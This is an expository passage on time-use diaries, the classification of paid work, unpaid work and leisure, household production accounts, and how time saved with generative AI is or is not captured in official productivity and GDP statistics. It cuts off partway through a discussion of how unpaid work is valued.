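# Time-use accounts of paid work, unpaid work and leisure, and the measurement of productivity gains from AI

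## How adult time is classified and how productivity is measured

Time-use research studies how people spend their day. Economists in the field usually divide adult time into market work (work for pay or profit), non-market work, also called household production (unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning, care, shopping and household paperwork), and leisure (activities people enjoy for their own sake). They classify sleep, washing and eating separately as personal care. Labour productivity, which comes from a different branch of official statistics, is officially recorded output divided by officially recorded hours worked, and it counts only hours of market work.

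Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or computer code on request, has brought time-use and productivity statistics together. Much of the evidence on AI at work is about time savings, meaning how many fewer hours people need to do the same tasks with AI. A worker who finishes early can take on another task, go home, or stay at the desk and read the news. People also use AI for unpaid tasks at home, where no employer records their hours. Whether the saved time raises measured productivity depends on how people use it and, to a surprising extent, on how statisticians count hours.

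### How a time diary works

A time diary records everything a person did over a day, with start and end times. The main American source is the American Time Use Survey, which the Census Bureau has conducted for the Bureau of Labor Statistics since January 2003. Interviewers spoke to about 6,100 people for the 2025 round (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *American Time Use Survey*, 2026). The sample comes from households that have recently finished their last interview for the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey of the American labour force. Statisticians pick one person aged 15 or over at random from each household, and an interviewer telephones that person once to ask about the day before, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. Respondents go through the day in order, saying what they did, for how long and, for most activities, where and with whom.

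Asking people how they spent the previous day has an advantage over asking how many hours they usually work, because the answers have to add up to 24 hours and yesterday is easier to remember than a typical week. One day is a poor guide to how a particular person spends their time, so the results are useful only as averages over many people. Interviewers ask a quarter of the sample about a Saturday and another quarter about a Sunday to get enough weekend diaries, and statisticians then weight the answers so that weekends count for two-sevenths of the week.

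After the interview, coders give each activity a six-digit code from a list with 17 major categories and two finer tiers below them. Purpose usually decides the code. Driving to a stadium is coded as leisure, while driving to the office and playing golf with clients are grouped with work. "Making breakfast for my son" is a household activity and "watching television with my child" is leisure, because the child's presence does not make either one childcare. E-mail about work is coded as work, and an online purchase as shopping. By the same logic, a chatbot session belongs under work, household management or leisure depending on what the respondent used it for, if the respondent mentions the purpose.

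Each stretch of time gets only one code. A respondent who did two things at once names the main one, and the other is not recorded, except that interviewers ask separately about children under 13 who were in the respondent's care during other activities. In 2025, adults in households with a child under 13 spent 5.1 hours a day looking after a child while doing something else, most often leisure or housework. The averages for childcare as a main activity exclude this time.

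On-the-job leisure is time at the workplace, or on the clock, that a person does not spend working. Here too, a diary can capture such time only to the extent that people report it. If a respondent describes the morning as "work, nine to one", the coder enters four hours of work, even if the respondent spent part of that time checking football scores.

### The averages for 2025

In the table, market work is the published category of working and work-related activities. Non-market work is the sum of the categories for household activities (1.99 hours a day), purchases of goods and services (0.69), care of household members (0.49) and care of people outside the household (0.15).

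| Hours per day, people aged 15 and over, 2025 | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market work | 3.32 | 3.82 | 2.84 |
| Non-market work | 3.32 | 2.69 | 3.92 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.16 | 5.58 | 4.76 |
| Personal care, eating and drinking | 11.01 | 10.83 | 11.18 |
| Education, civic and religious activities, calls and mail, other | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.30 |

On this grouping, Americans spend equal time on market and non-market work, to the second decimal place. The exact match is a coincidence, but the rough equality means that productivity statistics leave out about half of the work Americans do. Women do about an hour and a quarter more non-market work a day than men, and men do about an hour more market work. Personal care includes 9.03 hours of sleep a day, and leisure includes 2.61 hours of television.

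These figures look low to anyone with a full-time job because they are averages over all seven days of the week and the whole population, including pupils and pensioners. Employed people worked an average of 5.02 hours a day over the week and 7.66 hours on the days they worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* web page of latest figures. The market category also includes commuting, looking for a job and other related activities. Without them, the average for the whole population falls from 3.32 hours to 3.03.

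The 2025 diaries omit 30 September to 11 November, a stretch of 43 days or about 12 percent of the year. Interviewers made no calls while parts of the federal government were shut down, from 1 October to 12 November, and each interview covers the previous day. Statisticians used the diaries from 12 November to 30 December to represent the whole fourth quarter, so a period that includes Thanksgiving and Christmas also represents October. People due for an interview during the shutdown had fewer chances to take part afterwards, and few did, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown* notice. Past diaries vary little with the season, so using late-year diaries for October is less of a concern for the large categories. But the shutdown itself may have changed how people spent their days, and the bureau cannot quantify the effect. Small differences between the 2024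 and 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence of any change in how people use their time.

### The third-person criterion

Cooking and watching a film at home are both unpaid, so pay does not distinguish unpaid work from leisure. The usual rule is the third-person criterion, also called the third-party criterion, which counts an unpaid activity as work if someone else could be paid to do it with the same result. It goes back to the economist Margaret Reid, who objected in *Economics of Household Production* (1934) to the omission of domestic production from national income. Peter Hill, an economist who wrote on national accounting, formulated nearly the same rule in the late 1970s, probably without knowing of hers. Wood (1997) noted in *The First World/Third Party Criterion* that most models of household production use Reid's rule to decide which activities count as production.

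An activity counts as work if someone else could do it and still provide the benefit, whether or not the person enjoys it. Cooking is therefore work, even for someone who loves it, because a family can hire a cook or order from a restaurant and still have dinner. Sleep is not work, because paying someone else to sleep would not make a person less tired. Watching a film is not work either, because a substitute could report the plot but could not provide the experience of watching it.

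Sleeping and watching a film fail the criterion for much the same reason, so it separates work from everything else but cannot divide the rest into personal care and leisure. That division depends on a judgement about what people do for its own sake, and researchers disagree about it. For example, nobody else can do the learning when someone studies for an exam, but few people would call studying leisure.

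Some other activities are also hard to classify as work, mostly because it is unclear whether someone else could do them "with the same result". A nanny can bath a child as well as a parent can. It is less clear that a bedtime story from a nanny is the same as one from a father, yet coders put both the bath and the story under childcare. In a few places the published categories don't follow the criterion. Having a haircut is classified under purchases of services, although nobody can send a substitute to have it. Volunteering for an organisation would easily meet the criterion, but it is grouped with civic and religious activities and so is left out of the total for non-market work above. Both categories are small, with professional and personal services taking 0.10 hours a day and volunteering 0.12.

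Wood made the more basic objection that the criterion implicitly applies a market standard to activity outside the market. Something with no paid counterpart cannot qualify as work, however much effort it takes, and the range of paid counterparts differs between rich and poor countries and from decade to decade. The objection is fair in principle, but it makes little practical difference for the tasks in which AI is likely to save time at home, such as paperwork, shopping and meal planning, because people already sell all of these services.

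### The production boundary

National accountants draw a narrower line, called the production boundary, around the activities that count towards gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that a country produces. *Production Boundary of the SNA* describes the boundary set by the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook for these accounts. The boundary includes all goods and services that producers supply to others, all goods that producers keep for themselves, and the housing services that owner-occupiers in effect provide to themselves. It excludes other unpaid services that a household produces and uses itself.

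The production boundary includes potatoes that a family grows for its own table but excludes the work of cooking them. If a household hires a cleaner, her wage adds to GDP. If the household lets her go and does the same cleaning itself, GDP falls by that amount. Knowledge-capturing products, a class that includes computer programs, count when a firm makes them for its own use but not when a household does. GDP therefore excludes a budgeting program that a person gets a chatbot to write for the family.

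The economists who built the national accounts knew they were omitting household production. Simon Kuznets, whose work at the National Bureau of Economic Research laid the foundations of the American accounts, followed existing practice and made no estimate for it. The National Research Council's *Beyond the Market* (2005) recounts that his 1934 report to Congress also warned that little about a nation's welfare can be inferred from such a measure of national income. Reid's book came out the same year. Her idea eventually entered the SNA through Hill's version of it, when the 1993 edition recognised a general production boundary broader than the one used for GDP. Official statisticians therefore accept that cooking dinner at home is production, but they still exclude it from GDP.

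Recent proposals would have countries report unpaid household work alongside the main accounts. Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) recommended publishing both hours and values for unpaid household services, with separate lines for childcare, adult care, nutrition, transport, household management, laundry and clothing, shopping and information services. They also proposed dividing care into active and supervisory care, which would capture some of the hours missed by a diary that records only one activity at a time. The values depend on the method used to price an unpaid hour, and there is more than one.

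### Output and hours in the official figures

The headline American productivity figure covers only part of GDP. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it is an index of real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by an index of hours worked. Output is GDP minus what general government, non-profit institutions and households produce, and the hours worked to produce it are excluded too. The remaining business sector made up about 77 percent of GDP in 2025. The most widely quoted series also excludes farming and covers about 76 percent. If a city hall clerk uses AI to halve the time spent on a report, neither series changes.

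Productivity measures exclude two kinds of household output. GDP omits unpaid housework, and although it includes the housing services of owner-occupiers, statisticians subtract these before calculating productivity. The denominator, hours worked, includes the hours of the self-employed and of unpaid workers in family firms. If a daughter works the till in her parents' shop without pay, that time counts toward the business sector's hours, but the time she spends making the family's dinner does not.

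Hours are harder to measure than one might expect. The main source is a monthly survey of employers, the Current Employment Statistics survey, and employers know how many hours they pay for, which can differ from how many hours people work. Statisticians correct for the difference in two steps. They remove paid leave with data from another survey of employers, and they add unpaid extra hours with data from the Current Population Survey, in which people report the hours they actually worked:

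hours worked = hours paid × paid-leave ratio × off-the-clock ratio

Between 2006 and 2021 the paid-leave ratio averaged about 0.928 and the off-the-clock ratio about 1.043, so hours worked were about 97 percent of hours paid.

Measuring hours worked is fairly straightforward for workers on an hourly wage, since statisticians assume that employers pay for every hour they work. It is harder for salaried employees, about 39 percent of the total, because the bureau instructs employers to report the standard workweek for them. An employer with a 40-hour week therefore enters 40 whether the person worked 36 hours or 50. Statisticians correct for this with the off-the-clock ratio, which assumes that a full-time salaried worker's paid week equals their usual hours, up to a maximum of 40.

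Official hours capture only some of the time saved with AI. If a salaried manager who is paid for 40 hours a week uses AI to cut her working week from 45 hours to 43, her off-the-clock hours fall from five to three, and official hours fall too. If a colleague who used to work exactly 40 hours now regularly goes home after 38, statisticians treat 38 hours as his usual week and therefore as his paid week. They find no gap between the hours he works and the hours his employer pays for, so they leave the employer's figure of 40 unchanged. His two saved hours stay in the official total even though he reported his hours truthfully. If he leaves early only occasionally, statisticians estimate the chance that the time off was paid leave, and only the part they treat as unpaid lowers the total.

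The economists Harley Frazis and Jay Stewart compared the work hours people reported in the Current Population Survey with time diaries and found the reports accurate on average. However, workers with more education overstated their hours, and those with less education understated them. These errors cancel in a national total, but they may not cancel in a comparison between occupations that use AI heavily and occupations that do not, if the two groups differ in education.

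Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. From the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, growth averaged 2.1 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. This faster growth is weak evidence of an AI effect, because 2.1 percent is also the average since 1947, and the bureau lists investment, the use of capacity, management and workers' skill and effort among the many things that affect productivity. Short-run figures are also imprecise. In August 2026 the bureau revised first-quarter growth from an annual rate of 0.3 percent to 0.8 percent. A revision of that size could easily obscure an AI effect of a few tenths of a point.

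### Where two saved hours go: a worked example

Suppose a worker makes 40 units in a 40-hour week, and AI then cuts the time needed to 38 hours. The rows of the table below differ only in how the two spare hours are used and recorded.

| What happens to the two hours | Units | Recorded hours | Units per recorded hour | Change in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive extra work | 42.1 | 40 | 1.053 | +5.3% |
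| Worker leaves early, and the record shows it | 40 | 38 | 1.053 | +5.3% |
| Worker leaves early, and the record does not show it | 40 | 40 | 1.000 | none |
| Worker idles at the desk | 40 | 40 | 1.000 | none |

In the top row, the worker makes 40/38 units an hour for the full 40 hours, which gives 42.1 units. In the next row, output stays at 40 units while recorded hours fall to 38, so output per hour is the same as in the top row. Saving 5 percent of hours raises productivity by slightly more than 5 percent because the same output is divided by fewer hours. In general, if AI saves a share *s* of working time, productivity rises by *s*/(1 − *s*), here 0.05/0.95.

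The productivity figure alone does not show whether output rose or hours fell. GDP grows in the first row of the table and is flat in the second, so one has to look at output and hours separately. The two rows with no change in productivity are identical in all three series, but the worker is better off in both, with either two hours at home or a slower afternoon at the office. An hourly worker who clocks out early belongs in the second row, and a salaried worker whose hours fall from 40 to 38 belongs in the third.

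Real cases will usually be mixtures. If the worker spends one of the two saved hours on extra units and is idle for the other, output is about 41.1 units over 40 recorded hours and measured productivity rises by 2.6 percent, half the full gain. The assumption that saved time is equally productive is also strong. Even without idle time, the recorded gain will be smaller than 5.3 percent if the extra work is worth less than the usual work, or if the worker spends the time polishing the same 40 units in ways statisticians can't observe.

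When someone uses AI at home to finish insurance forms and the week's meal plan in half the time, GDP and hours worked do not change, because neither measure includes unpaid household work. They change only if the person spends the saved time on paid work. A time diary could in principle show less household management and more of something else, but the change would be small. Household management took 0.17 hours a day in 2025, or about ten minutes, so even if AI halved it for everybody, researchers would be looking for a difference of five minutes a day in some 6,100 diaries.

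## American time diaries since 1965 and the definition of leisure

Researchers have collected national time diaries in the United States since 1965, and the diaries show large shifts in how adults divide their time between paid work, housework and leisure. In the best-known estimate, *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, Aguiar and Hurst (2007) found that leisure rose between 1965 and 2003 by roughly 6 to 9 hours a week for men and 4 to 8 hours for women. Ramey (2007) reworked the same diaries in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* and put the increase at 1 to 4 hours for men and 3 to 5 hours for women. They disagree about which activities count as leisure and about how coders in different years classified the same activity.

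### Joining five surveys

Aguiar and Hurst used surveys from 1965–66, 1975–76, 1985, 1992–94 and 2003, the first year of the American Time Use Survey. According to the working-paper version, *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2006), the 1965–66 survey reached 2,001 people, 776 of them in Jackson, Michigan, and covered only households in which someone had recently held a job outside farming. The 2003 survey reached 20,720 people.

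The 1965 survey had no retired households and nobody over 65, so Aguiar and Hurst kept only non-retired people aged 21 to 65 from every survey, which left 27,566 people. The surveys before 2003 used nearly identical lists of about 100 activities, while the 2003 list had more than 300. The two economists matched the lists activity by activity and then combined the results into broader categories. They counted most travel with the activity it served, so a drive to the supermarket counted as shopping.

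Americans in 2003 were also older and better educated on average than in 1965 and had fewer children, all of which affects how people spend their time. For the published article, the economists sorted people into 72 groups by age, education, sex and whether a child lived in the household, and kept each group's weight the same in every survey year. The trends therefore describe a population with a constant make-up.

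The table below shows how market and non-market work changed. It uses Ramey's reconstruction of the published figures, which is usually within ten minutes a week of the originals. Market work includes commuting and breaks, and non-market work excludes childcare.

| Hours per week, ages 21–65 | 1965 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, market work | 51.8 | 39.5 | −12.3 |
| Men, non-market work | 9.6 | 13.4 | +3.8 |
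| Women, market work | 22.5 | 24.8 | +2.3 |
| Women, non-market work | 32.9 | 22.6 | −10.3 |

Total work fell by about eight hours a week for both men and women. Men did less paid work and somewhat more unpaid work at home, while women did slightly more paid work and far less housework. In the 2006 version, nearly all of the drop in women's housework was in cooking, cleaning and laundry.

If leisure is counted broadly enough to include childcare, it rose by about ten hours a week between 1965 and 2003, both among women with jobs and among women without. The average for all women rose by only six hours because the share of women in the sample who had a job rose from 48 to 74 percent, and women with jobs had less leisure than women without.

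### Four measures of leisure

Aguiar and Hurst argued that, in principle, an activity is leisure if money cannot easily replace the time spent on it. A family can spend less time cooking by ordering a takeaway, but nobody can pay to watch an evening of television in less time. This definition is close to the third-person criterion. Since no survey measures how easily money replaces time, they reported four measures of leisure, from narrow to broad, and left readers to choose.

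| Change in hours per week, 1965–2003 | Men, Aguiar and Hurst | Men, Ramey | Women, Aguiar and Hurst | Women, Ramey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Television, reading, socialising, sport, hobbies, gardening, pets | +5.8 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +2.9 |
| 2. The same plus sleep, eating and personal care | +6.4 | +1.4 | +5.0 | +2.7 |
| 3. The same plus childcare | +8.3 | +2.0 | +6.9 | +3.9 |
| 4. All time except market and non-market work | +8.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 | +4.9 |

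The broadest measure is what is left of the 168 hours in a week, so it also includes studying, churchgoing, volunteering, visits to the doctor and, in the original version, care of other adults. Leisure rises on every measure in the table, with or without Ramey's changes, but the increase for men ranges from under an hour and a half to more than eight and a half hours.

### What Ramey changed

Her largest correction for men concerns lunch breaks. In 1965, 1975 and 1985, coders recorded meals and breaks at work separately from other eating, and Aguiar and Hurst counted them as market work. In 2003, coders put an ordinary lunch break under eating and drinking. Someone whose working hours and lunch break had not changed would therefore appear to work less and have more leisure in 2003.

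The 2006 version had instead suggested that the breaks were missing because unionised factory jobs with fixed rest periods had declined. This may be partly right, since men's meals and breaks at work fell from about 3.3 hours a week in 1965 to 1.7 in 1985, before the coding changed. But the three broader measures count lunch as leisure, so in those measures shorter breaks reduce leisure and cannot help to explain an increase.

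Gardening has a similar problem. The early surveys recorded yard work and pool cleaning as outdoor chores, but the 2003 survey did not separate them from gardening. Time in the combined category of gardening and pets rose from 0.64 hours a week in 1993 to 1.73 in 2003, mostly because the category now included raking leaves. Aguiar and Hurst knew of the change and thought it made little difference. Ramey removed the whole category from leisure, which lowered the increase in men's narrowly defined leisure from 5.8 hours to 3.9. The broadest measure is unaffected because it counts both gardening and yard work as non-market work.

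Childcare is harder to classify because the dispute is about more than coding. Aguiar and Hurst kept it out of non-market work, arguing that hardly anyone hires others to raise their children entirely. Ramey pointed to the large market in childcare and to a 1985 survey in which people rated their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10. Paid work scored 7, playing with children 8.8, and reading or talking to them 8.6, but general childcare scored 6.4, below cooking. She therefore left play, reading and teaching in leisure and moved feeding, bathing and other basic care into non-market work. She also moved care of other adults, which scored 6.4 as well, into non-market work.

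This is a sensible compromise, but it mixes two criteria. Playing with a child is work by the third-person criterion, because a babysitter can do it. Care of babies scored 7.2 for enjoyment, slightly above paid work, so it would be leisure by the enjoyment criterion. Ramey classed baby care as work partly because some surveys do not separate babies from older children, and she acknowledged that neither criterion is perfect.

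The trend in men's leisure on the broadest measure shows how much each choice matters. The increase in leisure equals the fall in market work minus the rise in non-market work, here to two decimal places:

original definition: 12.34 − 3.79 = 8.55 hours

Ramey's definition: 9.11 − 6.06 = 3.05 hours

The two results differ by 5.5 hours. Treating meals and breaks at work consistently accounts for 3.2 of those hours, and counting basic childcare and care of adults as work accounts for the other 2.3. The first change corrects an error, and the second is a judgement. Correcting only for meals and breaks gives an increase in leisure of 5.3 hours for men and 6.5 for women. Ramey's figures of 3.1 and 4.9 are better only if care such as bathing a toddler is regarded as work.

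The 1965 sample may exaggerate the increase in leisure in both versions. That survey required someone in the household to have had a job, so only 17 of the 840 men in it were without work. Men's employment fell by ten percentage points in the diary samples between 1965 and 2003, but by only about six in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a separate household survey that began in 1968. Men without jobs had 29 more hours of leisure a week than employed men in 2003, so the four-point difference could account for roughly an hour of the average increase.

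The two sides agree that inequality in leisure grew, with the gap between men who had not finished high school and male college graduates widening by more than 11 hours a week. By the original version of the second measure, leisure rose by 12.4 hours a week for the first group and did not change for the second. By Ramey's version, it rose by 7.1 hours for the first group and fell by 4.2 for the second.

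None of the extra leisure appears in GDP. Aguiar and Hurst estimated that leisure, including childcare, rose by 6.9 hours a week, and they valued the increase at market wages as 8 to 9 percent of GDP in 2003. Ramey's corrected figure for the same measure is 3.0 hours for men and women together, which would be worth a little under 4 percent of GDP at the same wages.

### A longer period and more age groups

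*A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2009) covers everyone aged 14 and over from 1900 to 2005. It defines leisure as the time left in the week after paid work, schooling, commuting, home production and a fixed 77 hours of personal care, which includes sleep and meals. Its estimates for the early decades are rough, especially for teenagers out of school and for the elderly.

| Leisure, hours per week | 1900 | 1960 | 1980 | 2005 |
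|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 14–17 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Ages 18–24 | 37.6 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| Ages 25–54 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 37.1 | 32.2 |
| Ages 55–64 | 37.4 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| Ages 65 and over | 47.9 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| All aged 14 and over | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 40.6 |

People aged 25 to 54 had no more leisure in 2005 than in 1900, while those over 65 had almost 14 hours more. The measured change in leisure can therefore depend on which ages are included. An earlier draft, Ramey and Francis's *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2006), averaged over the entire population, including children, and found that leisure per person was about the same as in 1900. Aguiar and Hurst left out pensioners, whose leisure increased most, and argued that this made their estimate too low.

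Whether studying counts as leisure matters most for the young. Between 1900 and 2005, paid work by 14- to 17-year-olds fell from 20.7 hours a week to 2.9, while school and homework rose from 6.3 hours to 24.0, averaged over the whole year. The two changes almost cancel, but if studying counted as leisure, teenagers would seem to have gained nearly 18 hours of it a week. Aguiar and Hurst's broadest measure counts studying as leisure, but their sample starts at 21, so this adds only about half an hour.

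For the period since 1965, Ramey and Francis gave three reasons why their results differ from Aguiar and Hurst's. As in Ramey's reply, they counted most childcare as home production and did not count meals at work as work. They also took working hours from the Current Population Survey instead of diaries. However, they treated gardening and pet care as leisure. They did so for pet care because early surveys had not recorded it as housework.

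They also compared their results with a 1930 forecast by the economist John Maynard Keynes that rising productivity would greatly increase leisure within a hundred years. American productivity in 2005 was more than nine times its level in 1900, while average leisure was 10 percent higher. Americans therefore took most of the benefit of higher productivity over the century as income.

### Household appliances as a precedent

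*Time Spent in Housework* (1974), by the sociologist Joann Vanek, found that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. Washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners had been expected to save time on housework, roughly as AI is now expected to save time on paperwork. Estimates of housework time varied little between surveys. Ramey and Francis drew on 18 studies of housewives from the 1920s to the 1950s that Vanek had collected, and the average hours in those studies had a standard deviation of only 1.8.

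The historian of technology Ruth Schwartz Cowan offered an explanation in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Part of it is that standards rose as washing became easier, and families changed their shirts and sheets more often. If a machine halves the time per load and the family washes twice as many loads, a diary will show no change in laundry time, although everyone has cleaner clothes. Housewives with machines also took over work that many middle-class households had once employed servants or laundresses to do.

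Some tasks also moved from the market back into the home. Families that had sent their clothes to a commercial laundry bought washing machines and washed them at home, and people with cars drove to shops that had once delivered. GDP no longer includes what those families paid the laundry, just as it no longer includes a cleaner's pay after a household lets the cleaner go. AI could have a similar effect if, for example, people stop paying a tax preparer and do their returns at home with a chatbot.

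Later estimates show a larger decline. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey 2009) linked the early diary studies to modern surveys, and Ramey and Francis used its figures to estimate hours by age. Women aged 25 to 54 did 50.4 hours a week of home production in 1900, 42.4 in 1960 and 31.1 in 2005. Their weekly hours fell by eight in the sixty years when the main appliances spread, and by about eleven in the next forty-five.

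These figures are compatible with Vanek's, because she studied women without paid jobs, while Ramey counted all women. Employed women do less housework, so the average falls as more women take jobs, even if the hours of full-time housewives stay the same. Home production by men of the same ages rose from 3.7 hours a week in 1900 to 17.3 in 2005. For everyone aged 14 and over, it fell only from 22.8 hours to 22.2, so a century of labour-saving machines did more to change who did the housework than to reduce the hours per person.

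Hours alone understate the benefits of household appliances. Ramey and Francis noted that most commentators agree appliances made housework much less physically demanding, even where they did not save time. A time diary counts an hour of scrubbing sheets on a washboard the same as an hour of loading a washing machine and folding the sheets.

### What diaries miss

The intensity of paid work is equally hard to measure. Ramey and Francis suspected that an office worker today dislikes work less than a factory worker did in 1900, but they could not show this with their data. Aguiar and Hurst noted in 2006 that on-the-job leisure, which diaries mostly miss, might be growing as employees spent more of their workday on personal e-mail and web browsing. If so, leisure increased more than they measured.

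Diaries also miss chores that run in the background, because each stretch of time gets only one code. If someone starts the washing and then sits down with a book for an hour, the diary records a few minutes of laundry and an hour of reading, even if the reader gets up twice to check on the machine.

Changes in how surveys code activities can also distort trends. Between 1993 and 2003, women with children appeared to lose more than five hours a week of leisure, narrowly defined but including play with children, while women without children lost less than one. Aguiar and Hurst thought the main reason was that the 2003 survey paid special attention to time with children. An afternoon in the park that earlier coders had counted as leisure could now count as childcare.

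They checked this against children's diaries, which recorded when a parent took part in the child's activities. Those diaries showed parental time rising by at most half an hour a week between 1997 and 2002, while the adult surveys showed childcare by employed women rising by 2.6 hours between 1993 and 2003. A real increase of that size is therefore unlikely. Ramey pointed out that the 1993 survey had probably recorded too little childcare, which would also exaggerate the rise.

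An hour of leisure may also be worth less if it is fragmented or combined with another activity. Demo Memo's *The Leisure Time Paradox* (2012) summarises work by Almudena Sevilla, Jose Ignacio Gimenez-Nadal and Jonathan Gershuny, who found that leisure had risen since 1965 by 5.26 hours a week for men and 3.56 for women but had declined in quality. They judged quality partly by the number of separate episodes, whether people spent them with a spouse or other adults, and whether they did something else at the same time.

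Time diaries undercount vacations because interviewers cannot reach people who are away from home. If vacations had become longer, the diaries would have missed part of the increase in leisure, but other survey data for employed men show no strong upward trend in vacation time.

### The trend up to 2025

*Women Have Always Worked More Than Men*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, extends to 2023 Ramey and Francis's series on paid work and home production for ages 25 to 54. The title holds for Ramey and Francis's own estimates. In 1900 women did 58.3 hours a week of the two combined and men 53.1, and in 2005 women did 57.2 and men 54.1. But which sex works more depends on what counts as work. On Aguiar and Hurst's definitions, men worked about six hours a week more than women in 1965. Those definitions leave out childcare, which women mostly did, and include breaks and commuting,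 which took up more of men's time.

By a rough calculation, people aged 15 and over had about 41.5 hours of leisure a week in 2025, compared with Ramey and Francis's figure of 40.6 for 2005. In the 2025 diaries, they averaged 23.2 hours a week of market work, 23.2 of non-market work, and 77.1 of personal care and eating, which leaves about 44.5 hours. The calculation subtracts another three hours for schooling and travel to school, assuming these still take about as long as Ramey and Francis estimated for 2005. The two leisure figures use different sources for working hours and slightly different definitions of housework, so the difference of about an hour is not evidence of a real increase.

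## The US household production account and the value of unpaid work

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, also estimates the dollar value of the unpaid work that GDP leaves out. Its supplementary account covers cooking, cleaning, childcare, shopping, gardening and household odd jobs, and adding their estimated value to GDP gives extended GDP. The estimate is based mainly on time-diary hours, so it falls when people do the same housework in less time. This makes the account a poor guide to AI's effect on household work, although few official sources describe unpaid work in as much detail.

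BEA also publishes the account infrequently. Its *Household Production Economic Statistics* web page lists seven editions since 2000, three to nine years apart, so any effect of AI will show up late.

### From diary hours to dollars

In the latest edition, Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, treated the household as a firm that its members own and that sells its services back to them. The firm makes no profit, so the value of its services equals the cost of producing them:

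P_G G = RK + WL + P_M M

The left side is the quantity of household services, G, times their price. On the right, L is hours of unpaid work from the American Time Use Survey and W is the hourly wage of paid household workers. K is the stock of durable goods such as cookers and cars, and R is the yearly cost of using them. M is materials such as food, at price P_M. A home-cooked dinner is therefore worth the cook's time at a housekeeper's wage, some wear on the cooker, and the ingredients. Subtracting the ingredients leaves value added (RK + WL), which is the part that belongs in extended GDP because GDP already includes the groceries.

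Unpaid work accounts for most of the estimated value of US household production. *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (Bridgman, Craig and Kanal, 2022) valued 308 billion hours of unpaid work in 2020 at a wage of $12.71 an hour, or $3.9 trillion. The services of durable goods added another $1.4 trillion, for a total equal to 25 percent of GDP.

The 2026 edition counts fewer durable goods. Bridgman dropped boats and other recreational goods, along with the share of car use that goes to commuting and leisure, because nobody can delegate those activities. He split the rest among the services by rough rules. For example, he counted half of vehicle use as household transport and divided kitchen and laundry appliances equally between cooking and housework. He considered the imprecision minor because household production uses little capital and the data on hours are good.

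He also left out housing and home computers, because people use both for leisure as well as for household work. Leaving out housing doesn't affect extended GDP, which already includes it. But because he left out computers, a home computer adds nothing to household production, even when someone uses a chatbot on it to sort out the family's insurance. A chatbot subscription adds nothing either, because the only materials in the account are food, household supplies and half of motor fuel. By contrast, when a family buys a dishwasher, the account gains the machine's services and loses the hours the family no longer spends washing dishes.

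### The estimates for 2024

| Service, 2024 | Value including materials, $ billion | Share | Value added, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2,849 | 38% | 1,370 | 24% |
| Housework | 1,141 | 15% | 1,046 | 19% |
| Transport | 1,139 | 15% | 932 | 16% |
| Household management | 1,084 | 14% | 989 | 18% |
| Childcare | 667 | 9% | 667 | 12% |
| Shopping | 489 | 7% | 489 | 9% |
| Adult care | 155 | 2% | 155 | 3% |
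| Total | 7,525 | 100% | about 5,650 | 100% |

Household value added was 16 percent of extended GDP in 2024, or about 19 percent of the rest of the economy. The $7.5 trillion of household services made up 30 percent of extended consumption. This share is larger partly because households produce only consumption services, whereas GDP also includes investment and government. The consumption figure also includes ingredients, and Americans spent over a trillion dollars on food for the home.

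Both shares have fallen since 2003, when they were 18 percent of extended GDP and 33 percent of extended consumption. The mix of services has hardly changed.

Household management is the service AI can help with most directly, because it includes paperwork, bills and planning. But Bridgman's category also includes gardening and home maintenance, which involve physical work that a chatbot cannot do. This broader category makes up 18 percent of household value added, while household management in the narrow sense made up only 5 percent of non-market work in the 2025 diaries. Most of the trillion dollars is therefore probably for work that AI can do little to shorten.

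### Which wage to use

Suppose a lawyer who takes home $60 an hour spends an hour cooking dinner in a town where a housekeeper costs $20 an hour and a professional cook costs $25. Under the replacement-cost method, statisticians value her hour at $20 if they use the wage of a generalist, the housekeeper, and at $25 if they use that of a specialist, the cook. Under the opportunity-cost method, they value it at $60.

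BEA uses the generalist wage. Gautham and Folbre (2026) did the same in *Household Production Time and Inequality in Material Living Standards in the U.S.*, arguing that skill at housework probably varies much less between people than pay does. A specialist wage fits the task better, but a lawyer may need an hour to make a dinner that a cook makes in 30 minutes, and statisticians would have to adjust for the difference. The generalist wage avoids this adjustment by assuming that everyone is equally good at housework.

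The wage used to value household work may also be too low. Much of this work comes at awkward and unpredictable times, so a family that wanted to hire someone for all of it might have to pay them to be on call. Gautham and Folbre tested this by doubling the wage, which raised the value of household production in every year but did not change their main findings.

The opportunity cost method values housework by what people give up to do it. Its main weakness is that it assigns a higher value to mopping the same floor if a lawyer does it than if a cashier does. It also requires a hypothetical wage for everyone without a job, and a person's pay indicates at best the value of the last hour they spend on housework, not the average hour.

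Schreyer and Diewert (2014), in *Household Production, Leisure, and Living Standards*, worked out when each wage is the right one. In the simplest economic model, the lawyer would never cook, because an hour of paid work would buy three hours of a housekeeper's time. Since people like her do cook, the two economists assumed that household work can be worth doing for its own sake. For a person who is free to choose her working hours, the value of the last hour at home then has two parts:

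w = w_N + (w − w_N)

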